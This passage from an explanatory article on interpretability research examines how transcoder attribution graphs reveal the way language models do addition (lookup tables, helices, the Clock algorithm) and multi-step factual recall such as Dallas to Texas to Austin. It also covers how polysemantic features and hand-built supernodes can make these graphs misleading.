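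Lindsey and colleagues found a cleaner result in academic citations, where the "_6 + _9" feature also fires. In one example, the model completes a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the model predicts a year ending in 5. When they replaced "_6 + _9" with a "_9 + _9" feature, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected.

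The same experiment separated direct from indirect effects. Although the "_6 + _9" feature stores a result, suppressing it had only a weak direct effect on the predicted year. The indirect effect, through the sum features and the features that promote particular numbers, was strong enough to change the prediction.

The feature also fires in a table of astronomical measurements. Earlier observations in the table lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and when a new one begins at minute 6, the model predicts that it will end at minute 45. The model also completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. Features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9 by default, but when other features indicate that the expression has another step, the 4 + 5 features also help activate features that use 9 as an intermediate result in reaching 27.

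These examples make it unlikely that the model has memorised the answer to 36 + 59. Memorising every sum of two numbers below 100 would take 10,000 entries, whereas a table of last digits needs only 100 and works for larger numbers too.

### Heuristics in the model's own neurons

The experiments so far all use transcoder features, so the transcoder itself could have divided the calculation into tables. Nikankin and colleagues avoided this problem by studying the neurons of four models, including Llama 3 8B and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. They replaced a component's activity during one calculation with its activity during another, and measured how much the answer changed. For the four basic operations, a circuit of the most important attention heads and MLPs accounted for 96% of Llama 3 8B's performance. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for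 most of that performance.

Nikankin and colleagues then plotted the neurons' activity and compared it with a list of recognisable patterns, such as "the first number is even" or "the result is between 150 and 180". A neuron matched a pattern if the calculations that most strongly activated it overlapped enough with those the pattern covers. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91% matched at least one pattern. Some responded to a single number and passed information to later layers, much like add features. Others responded to both numbers and promoted suitable results, much like lookup-table or sum features. They call the collection a "bag of heuristics". Each neuron slightly raises the logit of the correct answer, and together they make it the most likely token.

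Switching off all the neurons that matched one pattern lowered accuracy on the relevant calculations by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other calculations generally fell less. Calculations that the model got wrong had slightly more matching neurons, on average, than those it got right, so the mistakes did not come from missing entries in a table. Instead, the matching neurons gave the correct answer less total support when the model was wrong.

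This is good evidence that the original models contain units that respond to particular combinations of numbers. But the 91% depends on a list of patterns that people drew up, as Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge. Some of those patterns, including whether a number is even, repeat at regular intervals, so a model that represented numbers as positions on circles would also produce them.

### The helix and the clock

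Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed such a model. They studied GPT-J and two other models, and started with how the residual stream represents a single number. Part of GPT-J's representation grew steadily with the number. Other parts repeated every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. They combined these patterns into a formula:

$$\text{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top}$$

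The periods $T_1$ to $T_4$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and $C$ is a matrix fitted to the model's activations. Each period places the number on a circle. On the circle with period 10, numbers with the same last digit share a position. On the circle with period 100, each number below 100 has its own position, but neighbouring numbers are close together and hard to tell apart.

To test the formula, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then inserted information about the right one. Inserting the model's own activation vector raised the correct answer's logit by 8.34 at the most effective layer. Inserting the helix, which describes the number with only nine functions, raised it by 7.21. A standard compression method with the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. The helix seems to contain most of what the model uses in addition. It did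 worse than the compression method on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so it probably doesn't fully describe how the model represents numbers.

With numbers on circles, addition becomes rotation. On the circle with period 10, each step is 36 degrees, so 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. The angles add up to 540 degrees. After removing one full turn, this leaves 180 degrees, the position of numbers ending in 5. Because of the resemblance to moving a hand around a dial, researchers call the method the Clock algorithm. It needs products of the two numbers' coordinates:

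$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta .$$

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy the two helices to the last token. MLPs in layers 14–18 then build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted combinations of waves to the inputs of 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total. Replacing the real inputs with the fitted ones preserved about three quarters of the model's performance.

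However, they could not isolate the multiplication in the formula above. They have strong evidence that the model represents the two numbers and their sum as helices, but weaker evidence about how it computes the sum's helix from the other two. The attribution graph shows lookup tables at this step.

### How a circle can become a table

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier research on arithmetic into work that found algorithms and work that found heuristics. But Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark both studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and the two accounts can describe the same calculation. Consider a feature that reads both numbers from the circle with period 10 and has the input

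$$h(a,b) = \cos\frac{2\pi(a-6)}{10} + \cos\frac{2\pi(b-9)}{10} .$$

The input reaches 2 only if $a$ ends in 6 and $b$ ends in 9. If one digit is off by one, the input drops to about 1.81. With a threshold of 1.9, the feature fires only for "_6 + _9", in that order. Its operand plot looks like an entry in a lookup table, although all its information comes from circles. With a low enough threshold, it would also fire for nearby digits.

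Ameisen and colleagues report that some of their important features resemble the neurons to which Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves. Other features, such as one for numbers that begin with 95, cannot be described this way. They acknowledge that their features may not be the simplest way to divide the calculation, and that some of the less important, roughly periodic ones could be artefacts.

The joint review that Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce uses addition to illustrate how transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. Training encourages a transcoder to preserve information, but not the arrangement of the model's representations. A transcoder may therefore give the right output for every prompt even though its features don't show that the model places neighbouring numbers next to each other.

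Experiments with sparse autoencoders, which are trained under similar pressure to keep few features active, show how this can happen. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes autoencoders trained on points from a circle. They could slightly reduce their training loss by using many features, each active on a small part of the circle. The data's true structure was simple and known, and the division into pieces came from the training objective.

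In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied curved structures in language models and synthetic data. In principle, an autoencoder can represent a curve with a small group of features that are active together along its whole length, or with many features that each cover one region. They found that autoencoders often mix the two, which makes the curve hard to recognise from individual features. Changing only one of these features can also push the model's activity off the curve, to a point that matches no value of the concept. This may be why suppressing "_9" gave 91, which makes no sense as a sum of last digits.

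### Ten features on one curve

Claude 3.5 Haiku has a well-documented example of features that cover a curve. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how the model decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. To do this, the model must track how many characters are already on the line, although it receives only tokens.

Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that respond to the number of characters. One is active from about 35 to 55, and another from about 45 to 65. When they averaged the model's activity for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a continuous curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of its variation. Although the features alone make the model appear to sort lines into overlapping categories, they reproduced the curve closely, because two or three neighbouring features are active at once and their strengths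 indicate positions in between. The reproduced curve had slight kinks near the features' own directions.

The curve also affects the model's behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues edited the model's activations near the end of a line, moving them within those six dimensions to match a different character count. This changed whether the model predicted a line break.

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the features and the curve are both valid descriptions of the same thing, but the features split a simple object into many parts and interactions, which they call a "complexity tax". Shattering therefore doesn't necessarily make a graph false. The main risk is that a reader mistakes neighbouring pieces for separate entries that the model learned one by one.

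### Neurons that fit both descriptions

The best evidence on whether heuristics and trigonometry can be the same thing comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. Copying the internal result of "6+8=" into a question about months usually made the model answer February. Even when the model gave the wrong month, copying its internal result from the month question into an addition prompt produced the correct sum 63% of the time.

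Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in one MLP, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. When they set all 28 to zero, accuracy on addition fell from 95% to 24%. When they kept those 28 and set the layer's other neurons to zero, accuracy was still 86%. Each of the 28 neurons repeats its activity with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and neurons with the same period write to the same circle.

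Individually, the neurons resemble heuristics. One responds when an even number is added to an odd one, and another when both numbers are even. But each neuron also adds an arrow to a circle, and the arrows from neurons with the same period add up to one that points at the sum. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only the two neurons for even and odd sums, the model gave more probability to answers that were off by one. The researchers could also change the model's answers by editing the circles, although they had to make the edits ten times larger than the normal signal.

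Llama's neurons also differ in a way that affects the parallelogram constraint. Each neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream, $p$ and $q$, after passing the first through a smooth function called SiLU. Its activity is

$$\text{SiLU}(p)\,q, \qquad \text{where } \text{SiLU}(p) = \frac{p}{1+e^{-p}} .$$

Each neuron in Llama's MLP computes $\text{SiLU}(p)\,q$, where $p$ and $q$ are separate weighted sums of the inputs. The proof doesn't cover such neurons because it applies only to a threshold on a single sum. Since $\text{SiLU}(p) - \text{SiLU}(-p) = p$, two of them with opposite signs can compute the exact product $pq$, which the Clock algorithm needs. A standard transcoder feature does apply a threshold to a single sum, so the proof still constrains it. To imitate a multiplication in Llama, a transcoder has to combine many features, and the result may look like a lookup table.

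Llama may not multiply the numbers this neatly. In questions about months, days and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons read one number with $p$ and the other with $q$, but in ordinary addition all 28 mixed the two numbers in both readings. Claude 3.5 Haiku may also work differently. Ameisen and colleagues describe its neurons as applying a nonlinear function to a sum of inputs, and if so, the constraint applies to those neurons too.

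The tables are probably not entirely an artifact of the transcoder, because neurons in several models respond to similar combinations of numbers, and the argument for an intermediate step applies to any model with ordinary neurons. The sharp separation between entries is more likely to come from the transcoder. Replacing "_6 + _9" with "_9 + _9" changes the output from 1995 to 1998, but this doesn't settle the question, because moving from 5 to 8 on a circle would have the same effect as choosing a different table entry. Toy models with a known mechanism are a better test.

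### From one run to a general method

An attribution graph is an "execution trace" of a single run, so the graph for 36 + 59 contains the table's "_6 + _9" entry but not the others. A reader cannot tell from the graph whether the model has a full table or a rule for last digits. Researchers found the circular structure by comparing the model's activity on many numbers.

Ameisen and colleagues made a similar comparison with transcoder features. They selected the features that fired on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums and examined the weights between them that stay the same across prompts. Most of these connections made sense given the operand plots, and they ran from add features to lookup-table features to sum features, as in the graph for 36 + 59. Many features also promoted suitable answers directly, but almost no feature represented the complete answer until the last few layers.

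This shows that the circuit for 36 + 59 is part of a more general method. But the comparison still uses the transcoder's features. If those features have split a circle into pieces, combining all 10,000 graphs would give a complete lookup table without recovering the circle. The joint review therefore suggests that future work merge graphs from many prompts automatically and train replacement models that preserve the geometry of the original.

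For now, finding the geometry takes a lot of manual work, and features can be a useful starting point. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to study line breaks without features, by training probes to predict quantities they expected the model to track. They made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. They found the curves only after they saw from the features in an attribution graph that the model tracks the two separately.

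## Factual recall: chains of steps beside shortcuts

A model can work out a sum by a general rule, but no rule gives the capital of Texas. The model has to store that fact, so answering a question about capitals must involve a lookup. It matters which fact the model looks up. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it could look up the capital of Texas or a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

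If a model first identifies the state as Texas, it can use the same stored fact, that the capital is Austin, for Houston, El Paso or any other city it can place in Texas. With only direct links from city to capital, it would need a separate link for each city.

### The graph for the Dallas prompt

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt with "Austin". To find out how, Lindsey and colleagues labelled the features in its graph and grouped those with similar roles into "supernodes". Their "capital" supernode includes four features that fire most strongly on the word "capital", one that also fires on a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong province, and one that responds to words for "capital" in several languages. Other features have labels based on the words they promote. For example, "say a capital" features promote the names of capital cities, and "say Austin" features promote "Austin".

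The simplified graph includes these paths:

- "Dallas" → "Texas" → "say Austin"
- "capital" → "say a capital" → "say Austin"
- "Dallas" → "say Austin"

The word "Texas" isn't in the prompt, so the "Texas" features suggest that the model worked out the state. The edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin" is a shortcut that bypasses those features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model does reason in two steps and also uses the shortcut.

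"Say Austin" receives support from both "Texas" and "Dallas", and neither has to be sufficient alone.

The shortcut is harder to interpret than the chain because the same edge could arise in two ways. The model may have memorised an association from texts that mention both cities, or the edge could be an artefact of the transcoder. If a "Dallas" feature writes "this is in Texas" to the residual stream along with everything else about Dallas, it can promote "Austin" directly in the graph even if the model itself reaches "Austin" through Texas.

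### Suppressing and swapping the state

Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by suppressing one supernode at a time in the original model. They had labelled and grouped the features beforehand, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" led the model to continue with something other than a capital.

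So the model seems to handle the place and the type of answer separately. But suppressing "Dallas" can't distinguish the chain from the shortcut, because both start with it. A better test changes only the state.

For that, Lindsey and colleagues needed features for a different state. They made a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and found the same structure with "California" and "say Sacramento". They then suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" features from the Oakland graph, and the model answered "Sacramento".

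A direct link from Dallas can't explain this answer, since Dallas has no particular connection with Sacramento. The model must have used the injected information about California.

Lindsey and colleagues made similar swaps with other places. Some needed stronger injections before the answer changed, and in these cases the injected features did not represent a US state. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features fit less naturally into the mechanism active on a prompt about states.

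### How much of the answer goes through Texas?

A successful swap shows that the model has an internal representation of the state that can determine which capital it names, but not how much the model's answer depends on that representation when nothing is swapped.

Imagine two models that both give "Austin" a logit of 5. In one, "Texas" contributes 4 and the shortcut from "Dallas" contributes 1. In the other, "Texas" contributes only 0.5 and the shortcut contributes 4.5. Suppose that "California" supports "Sacramento" as strongly as "Texas" supports "Austin", and that all the effects are linear. Swapping the states then has these results:

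| Change | Model that relies on the chain | Model that relies on the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| None | Austin 5, Sacramento 0 | Austin 5, Sacramento 0 |
| "Texas" off, "California" at normal strength | Austin 1, Sacramento 4 | Austin 4.5, Sacramento 0.5 |
| "Texas" at −4 times, "California" at 10 times normal strength | Austin −15, Sacramento 40 | Austin 2.5, Sacramento 5 |

At normal strength, the swap changes the answer only in the model that relies on the chain. The stronger swap changes the answer in both models, even though "Texas" supplies only a tenth of the ordinary logit in one of them. Swaps that work at normal strength are therefore more informative about whether a model relies on the chain.

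The reverse inference is less secure. A swap might need a strong injection because the shortcut dominates, or because the transcoder's features capture only part of the model's representation of a state. In that case, the rest of the representation stays in the error nodes and continues to support the original answer.

### Michael Jordan and recall by addition

Ameisen and colleagues found a different arrangement when they gave their 18-layer model the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model predicted "basketball" with 65% probability, and the graph had two main paths to that answer.

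One path starts at the words "plays" and "sport" and activates "say a sport" features, which promote basketball, football and other sports. The other starts at features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities and activates basketball-related features, which promote "basketball" and lower the logit of "football".

In additive recall, two paths can together identify the answer even if neither does so alone. Suppose the sport path adds 3 to the logits of "basketball", "football" and "tennis", while the Jordan path adds 3 to "basketball" and "NBA" and subtracts 1 from "football". The totals are 6 for "basketball", 3 for "tennis", 3 for "NBA" and 2 for "football". "Basketball" has the highest total because it is the only word whose logit both paths increase. If these were the only candidates, its probability would be about 89%.

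When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed either the "sport" features or the "Michael Jordan" features, the effect on the "basketball" logit was large, but the effect on the other group of features was comparatively small. One would expect this if the two groups were on parallel paths, because in a chain, suppressing an early group should also weaken the later ones. The Jordan path does contain a chain, and suppressing its intermediate "basketball discussion" features also had a large effect on the answer.

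Some groups, including "Michael Jordan", also have direct edges through attention heads to the "basketball" logit, so part of the association may be in the attention weights. The graph can't divide these edges into smaller steps because transcoders replace only the MLPs.

The last step of the Dallas graph may be partly additive as well. "Texas" features could promote words connected with Texas while "say a capital" features promote capitals, so both would support "Austin". But the graph also has "say Austin" features that receive input from both groups. If one of these fires only when both inputs are present, it acts as a lookup-table feature that stores "Austin" for the combination of Texas and capital. Additive and lookup-like recall can therefore contribute to the same answer, and both can follow a step that identifies the state.

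### The Dallas prompt in open models

If recall is partly additive, removing one kind of support should leave answers that fit the other. Experiments on Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters, gave this result. Lin (2025) describes them in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, a post on the blog of Neuronpedia, a website for making attribution graphs and changing the features in them. With the "capital" features suppressed, the model answered "Texas", the right place but the wrong type of answer. With the "Texas" features suppressed, it answered "Albany", the capital of New York. Adding a California feature produced "Sacramento".

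Lin calls the two suppression results strong evidence for the proposed circuit, but not proof. The "Albany" result also shows that, with "Texas" suppressed, any direct shortcut from "Dallas" was too weak to produce "Austin". However, the experiment used negative steering, which pushes against whatever the features normally promote. It may have overpowered a shortcut that would have been enough to produce "Austin" if the "Texas" features had simply been absent.

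Hanna and colleagues measured the swap in the same model, using a cross-layer transcoder with 2.5 million features. Their graph also contained "Texas" features. They set these to −4 times their normal activity at the "Dallas" position, and set the California features to 10 times theirs. They made the changes in layers 16–21, late enough for all the chosen features to have an effect. These were the most likely next tokens:

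| Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|
| "Austin" 44.1% | "Sacramento" 30.3% |
| "not" 7.7% | "San" 11.2% |
| "the" 5.3% | "Austin" 8.7% |
| "Texas" 4.1% | "not" 7.7% |
| "Fort" 3.6% | "the" 4.1% |

"Austin" still ranked third, even though the intervention was strong. The shortcut may have kept it there, or the model may have had information about Texas outside the features that Hanna and colleagues changed. "San" may be the start of "San Francisco" or another Californian city. If so, the injected features promoted places in California, not only its capital, as expected under additive recall.

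Both experiments depend on transcoders, so they leave some doubt about whether the state is the model's own intermediate step. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoided transcoders and studied the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. Like an attribution graph, their method treats attention patterns and normalisation as constants. It also replaces the neurons' nonlinear function with a linear one that gives the same output on the prompt, so a single backward pass can estimate every neuron's contribution.

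On questions about cities, states and capitals, Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons for particular steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the answer by steering those neurons. They didn't use a transcoder, so one can't have introduced the step. This is good evidence that at least one model identifies the state as an intermediate step, although it doesn't settle whether the shortcut in Claude's graph is real.

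None of these experiments shows how models store facts in general. The joint review that Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce makes this point about the Dallas prompt, and lists as an open question whether a model stores a fact in one place or redundantly across several layers.

### When the intermediate is a word still to come

Texas is an intermediate fact that the model never writes down. A model may also have an intermediate representation of a word that it is going to write later. The "accountant" features that lead Qwen-3 to write "an" are an example. Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for calling this planning:

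- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce the planned word or concept later than the next token.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

These conditions require more than the ability to predict a later word from the model's activations. A model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on is easy to predict, but it doesn't need to plan.

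Hanna and Ameisen illustrate the difference with "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later, which would satisfy the forward condition. But the model can predict "is" without that representation, so the representation probably doesn't cause "is" and fails the backward condition.

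They tested five Qwen-3 models on sentences that require the model to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. All five usually got "a" right, which is the more common article. Success with "an" depended on size:

| Model size | Sentences that need "an" | Features for the planned word |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters | always chose "a" | seldom active |
| 4 and 8 billion | partly successful, improving with size | far fewer active in failures than in successes |
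| 14 billion | right more than 80% of the time | many active in both |

A model can also compute a later word without using it to choose an earlier one. In another task, the prompt described a group of animals and said how many had left. Models with fewer than 8 billion parameters could often do the subtraction but mostly failed to choose "is" when one animal remained, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog". Finding a representation of the number 1 inside such a model would not show that it influenced the verb.

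Hanna and Ameisen also measured how much of the influence in each graph passed through features for the planned word. When a sentence needed "an", this share tended to be higher if the model got it right. Even then the share was not large, probably because much of the influence came from features that call for an article and promote both "a" and "an", so the features for the planned word only have to favor one over the other.

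An intermediate step such as Texas could have a small share of the total influence on "Austin" and still decide the answer. "Say a capital" features may account for much of that influence, but they also support "Sacramento". It therefore helps to trace the difference between the logits of two candidate answers as well as the logit of one.

Evidence for planning was weaker over longer distances. Hanna and Ameisen had the models complete rhyming couplets. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for the original rhyme and injected features for a new one. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, which is evidence of forward planning. Without intervention, the largest model rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time.

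To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word of each completed couplet and had the model supply it again while they steered it towards the new rhyme. The model was no more likely to produce that rhyme after the words it had written under steering than after the original words. The injected features had changed the ending, but the words before it did not seem to prepare for the new rhyme.

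The evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku is more convincing. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break before the second line. Steering the model away from these words and towards "green" changed the probability of the final word only when done at that line break.

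### What would count against an intermediate step

If a graph for the Dallas prompt had no "Texas" feature, that would be only weak evidence that the model had skipped the state. Lindsey and colleagues similarly found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. For the other poems, they could not tell whether the model had no plan or the transcoder had failed to capture it.

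A "Texas" feature that was active but had no effect would be stronger evidence. Suppressing it would leave "Austin" as likely as before, and replacing it with "California" would not make "Sacramento" more likely. Both results would be needed because a model that normally uses the state may still answer "Austin" when "Texas" is suppressed, if it has a shortcut or stores the fact in several places.

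The kind of error matters too. Suppose injecting "California" made the model answer "Los Angeles" while the "say a capital" features stayed active. The injected features would then seem to promote words associated with California without helping the model find the state's capital.

A swap would also be less convincing if unrelated features had the same effect. Hanna and Ameisen checked for this by changing random features in their "a" or "an" experiments. Setting these features to zero occasionally made the models less accurate, but multiplying them did not help, unlike multiplying the features for the planned word.

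Hanna and Ameisen's test of direct effects would also work here. If changing "Texas" still had its full effect on "Austin" when all other features were held fixed, the "say Austin" features would not be a necessary step between them.

Finally, a representation of the state should be useful for more than one question. If replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features changed the model's answer about the capital but not its answers about the state's largest city or governor, the features would be better described as part of a lookup table for capitals.

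## What polysemantic features and fuzzy groups do to a graph

The Dallas graph is easy to read because researchers labelled its features and grouped them under names such as "Texas" and "say Austin". A graph's edge weights are calculated, but people choose the labels and groups, so the description of a path can be wrong even when its weights are accurate.

### Features with several meanings

Some transcoder features still respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues point out that weak activations are often polysemantic, so the passages on which such a feature fires most strongly can mislead researchers if it fires only weakly on the prompt they are studying.

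In the Michael Jordan graph, for example, the "Michael Jordan" supernode contains a feature for the full name, features sensitive to "Michael", features for other celebrities, and features that also fire on unrelated concepts. One of these mixed features fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". Ameisen and colleagues keep such a feature if one facet of it is relevant to the prompt.

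This rule makes sense for a single prompt. The prompt doesn't contain "synergy", so that word can't have activated the feature. The feature's edges are also as exact as any others.

However, a feature writes in the same direction whatever activates it, so later features can distinguish Michael Jordan from synergy only with other information. Suppose a second mixed feature fires on "Michael Jordan" and on chess openings, and each mixed feature, when it fires, adds 2 to the input of a basketball feature with a threshold of 3. On "Michael Jordan", the basketball feature receives 4 and fires. On "synergy" or a chess opening, it receives only 2 and stays off. Jordan is therefore identified only by the two mixed features together. If a researcher labels each of them "Michael Jordan", the graph no longer shows that both are needed to identify him.

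The rule is riskier when a researcher applies the label to other prompts. Injecting the "synergy" feature into a prompt about another athlete would add everything the feature writes, including whatever it contributes to text about synergy. The researcher also picks the relevant facet after seeing the prompt and the answer, so a feature with more meanings is more likely to have one that fits by chance. Changing the prompt is a better test. If the feature stays active for other people called Michael but not for other basketball players, it probably has more to do with the name than the sport.

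Words with two senses cause a similar problem. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, describe a feature in Gemma-2-2B's graph for the Dallas prompt that fires on "capital" in passages about loans and financial markets. The feature may respond to the word in any sense, or it may add financial associations that have nothing to do with Texas. Patel and colleagues use a language model to group features and instruct it to keep a word's other senses in a separate group. Under Ameisen and colleagues' rule, the same feature could join the "capital" supernode, so two researchers could draw different simplified graphs from identical edges.

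### One concept, many features

Features can also be too narrow. In feature splitting, a transcoder has several features for what a person would consider one concept, each for different contexts. To test for this, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". A true "say during" feature would fire on all twelve, but no feature did. Features seemed less general in larger transcoders.

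The twelve predictions must have something in common, because the model raises the same token's logit each time, and that logit always depends on the same unembedding vector. But no single feature represents it. The transcoder may have split one general mechanism into several features, which would mislead someone comparing the graphs into thinking the model has a separate rule for each kind of context.

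In feature absorption, a specific feature replaces a general one in cases the general feature should cover. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities that doesn't fire for New York or Los Angeles. The sparsity penalty is a likely reason. If the output of a "New York" feature also includes the information that the city is in the US, the transcoder can reconstruct the MLP's output equally well without activating a separate "US city" feature, which lowers the penalty.

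Absorption can remove a step from a graph. Suppose a model represents "US city" the same way for Chicago and New York, but the transcoder has absorbed "US city" into its "New York" feature. The graph for Chicago then has a path through "US city", while the graph for New York goes straight from the city to the answer. This difference comes entirely from the transcoder, even though it looks as if the model memorised the answer for New York. The shortcut from "Dallas" to "say Austin" could have arisen this way.

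Smaller transcoders might have broader features, but they capture less of the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues think the solution will need a hierarchy with both broad and narrow features. For now, they group narrow features by hand.

### Labelling errors

Operand plots make arithmetic features unusually easy to label. When Ameisen and colleagues labelled the same features from text passages alone, they made many mistakes. For example, they mistook a "_6 + _9" feature for one that represents any sum ending in 5, because of the numbers that came next in the passages.

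Both labels fit those passages, but they differ on a sum such as 17 + 28, which also ends in 5. A "sum ends in 5" feature would fire on it, and a "_6 + _9" feature would not. If a "_6 + _9" feature is mislabelled "sum ends in 5", the explanation omits the lookup step, and the model appears to recognise the last digit of the sum directly.

Ameisen and colleagues also had trouble distinguishing features that estimate the size of a sum at different precisions. In other cases, they could not tell whether a feature responded only to certain numbers or those numbers were just common in the text. Most topics have no equivalent of an operand plot, so similar errors are harder to catch. The researchers suspect that labels such as "harmful request" and "unknown entity" group together features with different roles at different depths in the model.

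The word a unit fires on may also be a poor guide to what activated it. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 128 random MLP neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and traced their strongest activations back to the input tokens. The eight preceding tokens explained the activity well only in the first three layers. They did not test transcoder features, but those features read the same residual stream, where attention has added information from earlier tokens.

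Testing a feature on several related prompts can correct its label. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) describes a feature that peaks on the word "is" in the Dallas prompt, with an activation of only 3.6. Someone who saw only this prompt might label it "is". On related prompts the feature also fires on "as" and "the", and its activation reaches about 63 on a "the" just before "capital". Birardi and Paulo therefore label it "say capital".

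### How researchers form supernodes

The features in a supernode need to share only the facet that matters on the prompt. In the acronym graph, for example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. These differences don't matter for writing "DAG", which needs only the initial D. All three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. On a prompt about digital technology, these features might belong in separate groups.

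Ameisen and colleagues group features that fire in similar contexts, promote similar tokens or have similar edges, depending on the claim they want to make. They generally want the members of a group to promote one another and to have effects of the same sign on later nodes. They tried to automate the grouping by clustering features by their decoder vectors or their edges in the graph, but no method could produce all the groupings they needed, understandably, since the right grouping depends on the prompt and the claim. They did not measure how coherent their groups were and left readers to judge.

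After forming the groups, they combine the edges between features into edges between supernodes. For a source group $S$ and a target group $T$, the formula is

$$E_{S \to T} = \frac{\sum_{t \in T} f_t \sum_{s \in S} A'_{t,s}}{\sum_{t \in T} f_t} .$$

Here $f_t$ is the fraction of feature $t$'s input that comes from outside its own group, and $A'_{t,s}$ is the normalised edge from $s$ to $t$, which is the share of $t$'s input that $s$ provides. The result is a weighted average that gives less weight to features whose input comes mostly from other members of their group.

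Suppose "say Austin" has two features. The first gets all its input from outside the group, including 0.6 from "Texas" features. The second gets 0.75 of its input from the first and only 0.1 from "Texas" features, so its external fraction is 0.25. The edge from "Texas" to "say Austin" is then

$$\frac{1 \times 0.6 + 0.25 \times 0.1}{1 + 0.25} = 0.5 .$$

The plain average, 0.35, would understate the role of "Texas", because the second feature also depends on "Texas" through the first.

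### What a group can hide

The effects of features in a group can cancel. If one feature adds 3 to the "Austin" logit and another subtracts 2, the group adds 1 and looks unimportant, even though removing only the first feature would lower the logit by 3 and removing only the second would raise it by 2. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this when they follow their own criterion that the effects of grouped features should have the same sign.

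Grouping features can also make a graph show a path that doesn't exist. Suppose a "Texas" group has two features. The first gets all its input from "Dallas" but has no effect on "Austin". The second gets all its input from an error node and provides all the input to "Austin". The formula gives an edge of 0.5 from "Dallas" to "Texas" and an edge of 1 from "Texas" to "Austin". The simplified graph shows a two-step chain, but neither feature connects "Dallas" to "Austin".

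The risk is smaller if members of a group promote one another, because the first "Texas" feature might then activate the second. It also helps to check both the model's answer and the group's total activity when suppressing "Dallas". In this example, suppressing "Dallas" would halve the number of active "Texas" features but leave the answer "Austin" unchanged.

The size of a group affects such experiments too. In the acronym graph, the "say D_" supernode has six features and "say _A" has only one. Reversing the activity of "say _A" had little effect on the "DAG" logit, partly because the group is so small and partly because its influence passes through another group. The logit changed when Ameisen and colleagues set the group to −5 times its normal activity. A difference in effect between two supernodes may therefore reflect how many features the researcher put in each.

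### Grouping by probe prompts

Forming groups by hand takes a researcher an hour or two per graph, and the choices are hard to reproduce. Birardi and Paulo replace them with fixed rules. A language model first picks out the main concepts in a prompt and writes four or five related "probe" prompts. For the Dallas prompt, one probe is "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas". The researchers then record where each feature in the graph fires on the probes, and use these records to give it one of four roles:

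- **Dictionary features** peak on the same content word in at least 80% of the probes.
- **Concept features** peak on several related content words.
- **Relationship features** fire diffusely over much of the prompt.
- **"Say X" features** peak on words such as "is" or "the" just before a particular content word, and are in layer 7 or later.

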